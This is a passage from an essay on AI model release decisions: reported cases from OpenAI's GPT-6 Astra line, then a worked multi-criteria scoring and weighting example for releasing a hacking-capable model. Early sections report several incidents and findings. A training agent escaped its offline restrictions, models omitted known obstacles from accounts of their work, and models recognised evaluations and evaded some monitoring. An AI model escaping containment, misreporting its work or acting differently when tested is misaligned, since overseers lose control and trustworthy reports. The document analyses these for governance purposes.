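An opponent of vetoes could conclude that no company will keep a limit regardless of what it loses by doing so, and that companies therefore should not promise to. A supporter could conclude that companies should not be free to rewrite their own limits. The second conclusion is more useful because it suggests a remedy. A policy could require an outside review before a company loosens a limit, and not apply the looser limit to models the company has already trained, so that nobody could change the rule to release a finished model.

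A veto is also easier to keep if there is a way to meet the conditions for lifting it. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got round the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring detected this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. No benefit could justify an exemption during the pause, but the benefits lost to it were limited because OpenAI could end it by fixing the problem.

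### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI continued with part of the 6.1 generation. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 26 October 2026, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it again rated Critical for hacking.

In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI therefore tightened the default restrictions. It acknowledged that this hampers some legitimate research, and that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the security work it permits. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI has a real limit on the risk of misuse, because the company strengthened the safeguards as the capability grew, even though doing so hindered defenders.

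Jain gave poor reporting to users as one of two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, yet GPT-6.2 Astra was released with a similar fault. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as reporting that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Perhaps the fault was milder in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or perhaps the model's better behaviour elsewhere made up for it. Jain's quoted remarks don't give GPT-6.1 Astra's score or the level it had to reach, so they don't show which explanation is right.

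OpenAI could settle such questions by publishing the required level before it tests a model, for example that the model must misreport its work in no more than 2% of tasks, and then publishing the result. But a model that behaves well mainly when it detects a test could meet even a strict requirement and still exceed its permissions in real use. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising an evaluation, and was better at evading some of the monitoring.

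## One release decision worked through with numbers

None of the AI developers in the earlier cases published scores and weights for its options, so an invented decision has to show what such an analysis would contain. A company has trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws about as well as Claude Mythos Preview did, and no open-weight model comes close. The board looks two years ahead and has four options:

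- Withhold: only the company's own staff use the model.
- Hosted access: customers use the model on the company's servers, behind a filter for dangerous requests.
- Defender-first, then open: selected defenders use the hosted model for six months, and then the company publishes the weights.
- Open now: the company publishes the weights at once.

### Scoring the options

The board scores each of the four options on five criteria. On each criterion, the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100.

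| Criterion | Withhold | Hosted | Defender-first, then open | Open now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctability (K) | 100 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Low attacker gain (T) | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Defender gain (D) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Sovereignty (S) | 0 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Repairability (R) | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

Withholding scores 100 on correctability because the company controls every copy. Hosted access scores 90 because a rival could train its own model on the answers, and the company could not recall those answers. Defender-first release scores 30 because the company has full control for six months and almost none afterward.

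The company scores low attacker gain by forecasting the serious intrusions each option would add to those attackers could carry out with existing tools. It expects none if it withholds the model, 40 if it hosts it, 120 after a defender-first release and 200 if it publishes at once. A linear scale converts these to scores of 100, 80, 40 and 0. Hosting adds some intrusions because a few attackers will get past the filter. A defender-first release adds fewer than publishing at once because attackers get the weights six months later, after maintainers have patched many of the flaws.

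The forecast of zero for withholding assumes that the company's staff use the model safely. That assumption is optimistic, because the intruder at Hugging Face ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

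The company measures defender gain by forecasting how many critical flaws defenders will fix with the model's help. It forecasts none if it withholds the model, 5,000 with hosted access, 10,000 with defender-first release and 7,000 with open release now. Hosted access achieves only a moderate gain because the filter blocks some legitimate investigations and many small organisations never sign up. Defender-first release does better than open release now because the company checks reports and pays maintainers during the six months.

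Sovereignty here covers continued use, control of data and jurisdiction. Hosted access scores 20 because customers can use the model but a foreign government can cut them off, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Defender-first release scores 70 because someone else chooses which organisations get the model first, and the rest have to wait.

Hosted access scores 10 on repairability because customers can only report faults and adjust a few settings. Defender-first release loses only 20 points for its six-month delay, because users can make any repair they like once they have the weights.

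Each forecast is an average. The forecast of 120 intrusions might combine an 80% chance of 75 with a 20% chance of 300 (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 300 = 120). A board that is particularly worried about 300 intrusions should see both figures, because the score of 40 does not show them.

### A risk score gives the same answer every time

Suppose the company builds a risk score from correctability and low attacker gain, the two criteria that seem most related to safety. With equal weights, withholding scores 100, hosted access 85, defender-first release 35 and open now 0.

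Withholding scores 100 on both criteria, so its weighted score is 100 whatever the weights are. Hosted access always scores between 80 and 90. Spending a year refining the estimate of attacker gain would still leave withholding in first place.

### Two people, two sets of weights

Two board members, the security chief and the outside director, set swing weights for all five criteria, using the method from Britain's nuclear waste case. The security chief has spent her career cleaning up after break-ins, and the outside director comes from a country that trains no leading models.

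| | K | T | D | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set one (security chief) | 80 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Set two (outside director) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 60 |

Each set adds up to 300, so the total for an option is its weighted sum divided by 300. For hosted access under set one:

(80 × 90 + 100 × 80 + 60 × 50 + 30 × 20 + 30 × 10) / 300 = 19,100 / 300 = 63.7

The same sum for every option gives:

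| Option | Set one | Set two |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Hosted | **63.7** | 38.7 |
| Defender-first, then open | 56.3 | **73.3** |
| Open now | 34.0 | 72.0 |

The security chief should choose hosted access and the outside director should choose defender-first release, although they accept the same forecasts. Neither should choose to withhold, the option that the risk score recommended. If the board vetoed any option scoring below 50 on low attacker gain, it would exclude both open options, and hosted access would rank first under both sets of weights.

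Hosting narrowly beats withholding for the security chief, and the two would tie if she lowered her weight on defender gain from 60 to 38. The outside director's two best options are nearly tied, and he would prefer to publish at once if he raised his weight on sovereignty from 100 to 114.

### How far apart they are

The gap between the two board members looks large, but the choice changes quite near the security chief's end. Suppose she moves every weight the same fraction *x* of the way towards his. Hosted access starts 7.33 points ahead of defender-first release and finishes 34.67 points behind, so its lead is

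7.33 − 42*x*

The lead disappears when *x* is about 0.17. At that point the weights are roughly 70, 90, 63, 42 and 35, and both options score 59.3. A person with those weights would still sound like the security chief in a meeting, because both would put attackers first and correctability second.

Testing one weight at a time would have missed this. To overturn the choice of hosted access by changing a single weight, the security chief would have to cut correctability from 80 to 43 or attacker gain from 100 to 45. Or she would have to raise defender gain from 60 to 104, sovereignty from 30 to 74 or repairability from 30 to 61. These are all big changes, so an analyst who reported only them would call the result robust. But someone who becomes a little more sympathetic to dependent countries will probably shift several weights at once.

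### Regret, and why it needs a warning

When people can't agree on weights, an analyst may look for the option that nobody would regret much. An option's regret is the gap between its total and the best total under the same weights.

| Option | Regret, set one | Regret, set two | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 3.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Hosted | 0 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Defender-first, then open | 7.3 | 0 | 7.3 |
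| Open now | 29.7 | 1.3 | 29.7 |

Defender-first release has by far the smallest worst regret. The security chief loses 7.3 points under it, while the outside director would otherwise lose 34.7, but this comparison alone doesn't show that it is a fair compromise.

But those points are not the same unit. Each person's scale runs from 0, for an option that is worst on everything, to 100, for one that is best on everything, and the method doesn't ensure that going from 0 to 100 matters equally to both people. The security chief may see it as the difference between a national emergency and a safe year, while the outside director may see it as the difference between an inconvenience and none. If the security chief's scale mattered more than 4.7 times as much as the outside director's (34.7 / 7.3), hosted access would have the smallest worst regret.

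Somebody has to choose that factor, because it can't be derived from the weights. Setting it to 1 may be reasonable on a board where each member has one vote. It is much harder to defend when one person speaks for a company and the other for several million people who might lose access to the model. The table of regrets is therefore useful for starting a negotiation about a compromise, but it is poor evidence that one side is asking for too much.

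### Turning weights into exchange rates

A weight of 60 means little to most people. It helps to turn the weights back into things that happen. The swing on low attacker gain covers 200 serious intrusions, and the swing on defender gain covers 10,000 fixed flaws. The number of fixes that a person considers as good as one avoided intrusion is

(weight on T / 200) / (weight on D / 10,000)

For the security chief this is (100 / 200) / (60 / 10,000), or about 83 fixes. For the outside director it is (40 / 200) / (80 / 10,000), or 25.

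Either of them can now dispute the figure. If it isn't what they meant, the weight was wrong. The rates also assume linear scales, so the first fix counts as much as the ten-thousandth, which is doubtful if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

How to interpret the rates also depends on why fixing a flaw matters. JPT's *Asset Management* distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. People fix flaws mostly to prevent intrusions. If that is the only reason, then how many fixes equal one avoided intrusion is a factual question about computer security, not a value judgment.

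Suppose it takes *n* fixes to prevent one serious intrusion. The board can then combine both criteria into a single count of intrusions prevented, after subtracting those the release adds:

Hosted: 5,000/*n* − 40

Defender-first, then open: 10,000/*n* − 120

At the security chief's rate of 83, hosted access prevents about 20 intrusions overall and defender-first release prevents none. At the outside director's rate of 25, hosted access prevents 160 and defender-first release prevents 280. The two options are equal when *n* is 62.5. So this part of the disagreement may be about a number rather than values, and researchers could try to estimate that number, for instance by checking how often attackers used similar unpatched flaws.

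Combining the two criteria has a drawback, because the intrusions a release causes and those it prevents will hit different victims. A board member who thinks the company has a special duty not to equip attackers will want to keep the criteria separate, and she can express that duty by setting an exchange rate above *n*. The rest of the calculation uses the five original criteria.

### One even swap

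*Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 1998) addresses the difficulty of trading "apples and oranges and elephants" with a method that needs no weights. Aalto University's *Smart Choices* summarizes the method as making two options equal on one criterion and compensating for the change on another. The first criterion can then be dropped because the options no longer differ on it. ISSSP, a professional society, traces the idea to Benjamin Franklin, who advised a friend to list pros and cons and cross out those that balanced.

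The security chief can use it to compare hosted access, which scores 10 on repairability, with defender-first release, which scores 80. The facilitator asks her to imagine a version of hosted access that scores 80 on repairability, and asks how many extra intrusions she would accept to get it. If her answer agrees with her weights of 30 for repairability and 100 for low attacker gain, she would accept 42. The 70-point improvement in repairability is worth 21 points on low attacker gain (70 × 30 = 21 × 100), and 21 points correspond to 42 intrusions.

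| | K | T | D | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, as it is | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Hosted, after the swap | 90 | 59 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Defender-first, then open | 30 | 40 | 100 | 70 | 80 |

She considers the two versions of hosted access equally good, and she can now ignore repairability. Repeating the procedure for sovereignty, defender gain and correctability would leave two options that differ only on low attacker gain, with hosted access at 62 and defender-first release at 40. Her preference for hosting is therefore equivalent to 22 points on low attacker gain, or 44 fewer intrusions, which is easier to think about than a lead of 7.3 on a scale without units.

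The swap also checks the weights. She may well refuse to accept 42 break-ins so that customers can repair their own copies. If she would accept only 10, which are worth 5 points, her weight on repairability should be about 7 instead of 30, and the lead of hosted access grows from 7.3 to nearly 14. Her refusal wouldn't prove the weights wrong, because people give inconsistent answers to both kinds of question. The facilitator should show her the conflict and let her decide which answer to change.

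### Counting correctability twice

The forecast for hosted access is 40 extra intrusions. The analysts who made it assumed that the company would notice abuse, close accounts and improve its filter. If the company couldn't do these things, they might have forecast 90. So the score for low attacker gain already includes the benefit of correctability, and scoring correctability separately counts that benefit twice in favor of hosted access.

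If hosting the model and publishing it led to exactly the same intrusions, fixes and freedoms for ever, would the power to correct the model still be worth anything? Someone who answers no values correctability only for its results. If the forecasts already include all those results, correctability is a means objective, and the analyst should drop it. JPT treats scoring means objectives alongside fundamental ones as double counting.

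Without correctability, the security chief's remaining weights add up to 220, and her choice reverses:

| Option | With K | Without K |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 60.0 | 45.5 |
| Hosted | **63.7** | 54.1 |
| Defender-first, then open | 56.3 | **65.9** |
| Open now | 34.0 | 46.4 |

Her values and the forecasts have not changed. An analyst could get either result by quietly keeping or dropping one row, which is a good reason to have the analyst apply the test in front of the people who set the weights.

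The security chief has a reasonable case for keeping part of the weight. The forecasts stop after two years, but published model weights remain available after that. The forecasts also cover only harms that somebody foresaw, and correctability is most useful against the others. Commey counts ordinary misuse in one term and uses the irreversible-loss term only for harm that the other terms leave out. The security chief could similarly narrow her criterion to harm that occurs after the second year or that nobody foresaw, and then reweight it. Hosted access stays ahead if the narrower criterion is worth more than about 43 points, just over half of the original 80.

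Other pairs of criteria also need to be checked for double counting. In the Fable 5 case, the power to modify a model was one of five parts of sovereignty. Here it counts only toward repairability, so that an open model doesn't get credit for it twice. Similarly, an analyst who has scored correctability shouldn't add a bonus for quasi-option value, because both reward the company for keeping its choice open.

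### In the room

An analyst who does all this alone and sends the board a slide with the answer may miss the real problem. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025) gives an example. A large British organisation had paid consultants to interview its staff, model whether to open a new factory, and return with the best course of action. The organisation felt that the consultants had missed the real problem. Phillips, who also worked on Britain's nuclear waste analysis, then built a model with the people involved. They chose to refurbish an existing factory, and the organisation soon did so.

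Phillips uses decision conferences, meetings of a few days at which the people who will bear the consequences of a decision build the model themselves. A facilitator runs the process but does not offer opinions on the substance. An American consultancy held the first such conference, for about 20 managers of a lift manufacturer. Staff wrote up the results each evening and gave everyone the report at the end of the third day.

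Preparation for the release decision should start with deciding which objectives to count. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found in *Generating Objectives* that people facing an important personal decision left out many of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and that the missing ones mattered about as much as the ones they had listed. In a later experiment by the same researchers, business students choosing an internship listed 6.4 objectives on average, but picked out 19.6 as relevant from a prepared list. Challenging students to list nine more helped, but even those who took up the challenge reached only about 12 in total.

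Business students can overlook two thirds of what they want from a summer job, so a company's board can miss a whole group of victims. JPT recommends asking each person separately first, because members of a group anchor on one another's ideas and produce a narrower range. The company should collect lists from incident responders, volunteer maintainers and foreign customers before the board settles on five criteria.

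Scoring and weighting should happen in separate sessions, as they did in Britain. In the weighting session, each board member writes down weights privately. The facilitator then displays them side by side, reads each set back as exchange rates, and asks the members whose weights differ most to explain their reasons. Members may then change their weights, and the record should contain both the old and new weights.

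*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that people often make at this stage. Many come from ranking objectives by importance without looking at their ranges, as in the nuclear waste example of safety and cost. If someone says that security matters more than sovereignty, the facilitator should ask them to compare the two swings. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, also counts omitting swing weights or sensitivity analysis as a mistake.

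Sometimes people can't give a weight because it depends on something that nobody has specified. Phillips once asked radiologists to weight the benefits and harms of imaging agents for a typical patient. They did, but then doubted that the weights were useful, because they depended on the patient's age and condition. They eventually described eight kinds of patient and gave separate weights for each. The outside director might likewise want one set of weights if a rival is about to publish a similar model and another if nobody is.

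The members can agree on what to do without agreeing on the weights. In another of Phillips's cases, a manufacturer's board had refused for 11 months to redesign a product that had nearly killed a user. The directors disputed some of the probabilities and costs, so Phillips changed those figures in front of them. The old design came out ahead only if he made three changes together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting.

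The release decision won't end so neatly, because here the two sets of weights favour different options. The analysis can still help the board find a new option. Phillips describes marketers who praised a new product and accountants who thought it too expensive to develop. The two groups agreed to share the expense and the profits with an outside company.

Defender-first release publishes nothing for six months, so the obvious candidate here is a plan in which the board could give selected defenders hosted access now and vote on publication when the six months end. The security chief would keep full control until then, and the outside director would get the programme of repairs he values. But he would lose the promise of a release date, and dependent countries could not plan around a vote that might go against them. The board should score this option like the others, and the outside director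 may reasonably ask for something in return, such as a seat for those countries in the review.

### The release memorandum

Whatever the board chooses, someone should write down why. Risk management standards require organisations to record, communicate and review the results of risk assessments, and Ziosi and colleagues report that some rules, including the European Union's, require AI developers to give reasons for going ahead. They also find that developers mostly assess one risk at a time in their safety frameworks, and often omit or only imply how to combine several risks. It is especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

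A memorandum of a few pages could address that for this decision. It would list the options, the scores with their sources, each member's weights and the resulting exchange rates. It would include the totals with and without correctability, since the security chief's answer depends on whether it is counted. It would also record any vetoes and the names of the members who disagreed, with their reasons in their own words.

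Long documents can hide that nobody understands the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry about this because companies work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their safety documents, which may read well without any human understanding behind them. They propose that the decision-maker also sign a personal statement that they understand the decision, its framing, the system and the argument that it is safe. Others can then test whether the decision-maker can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters.

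Barrett and colleagues also ask for a list of simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. Here the list would include the straight-line scales, the forecasts that stop after two years, and the single score for every kind of attacker. The board would have to say why each is good enough, and it would struggle to justify the two-year limit. Barrett and colleagues tried out the method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument about AI and human extinction. They have not yet given the tests of understanding to real decision-makers, so nobody knows how well those tests would catch a director who has merely memorised the summary.

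The memorandum should end with the conditions for reopening the decision, as Commey recommends for any release rule. The calculation supplies figures for some of them. If the board had chosen hosted access, using the security chief's original weights, it could reopen the decision when:

- evidence suggests that hosting will add more than 84 serious intrusions instead of 40, because defender-first release would then come out ahead;
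- studies show that clearly fewer than 62 fixes prevent one intrusion;
- someone steals the weights, so that the company can no longer withdraw every copy;
- another developer publishes a model of similar ability.

The last condition shows why a trigger should start a review and not decide its outcome. Suppose a rival's release means that publishing this model would add only 20 intrusions, a tenth of the original forecast. The swing on low attacker gain is then a tenth as large, so the security chief's weight on it falls from 100 to 10, and defender-first release scores 63.3 against 56.7 for hosted access. But defenders can use the rival's model too. If the fixes made possible by publishing this model also fall to a tenth, the weight on defender gain drops from 60 to 6 and hosted access leads again, 59.0 to 50.6, so updating only the harms would have changed the decision by mistake.

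### Do these methods improve decisions?

The evidence that decision analysis improves decisions is thin. Phillips draws on more than 50 years of practice, and several of his clients acted on what they had worked out. But these are his own accounts, with no comparison group, and a board that finally redesigned a dangerous product might have done so without the analysis. Bond and colleagues cite research by Nutt in which organisations that used more criteria made better decisions. That supports the first step, deciding what to count, but doesn't show that weights and totals add anything. Well-run organisations may also be more likely both to use many criteria and to decide well.

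The choice of method can also determine the answer. Kujawski's *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* applied several common models to the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics and found that they could rank the same competitors differently on the same information. In the release example, each of the four options wins under some rule that a sensible person might propose. A board that gave lexical priority to low attacker gain would withhold the model, and one that gave it to sovereignty would publish at once. The security chief's weights favour hosting, and equal weights favour defender-first release, which scores 64 points to 54 for open now.

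That is a strong objection to using the totals as proof that a decision was right, but a much weaker one to the rest of the work, because the board needs to know that the rules disagree before it publishes weights it can't recall.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could give several similar groups the same file on an invented model and have half of them use the method while the others discuss the file as they normally would. A release decision has no agreed right answer, so the researchers couldn't mark the final choices. They could check whether each group noticed a concern hidden in the file, and whether its members gave cost or security a different weight when the range doubled. They could also ask each member afterwards to explain why a colleague had disagreed.
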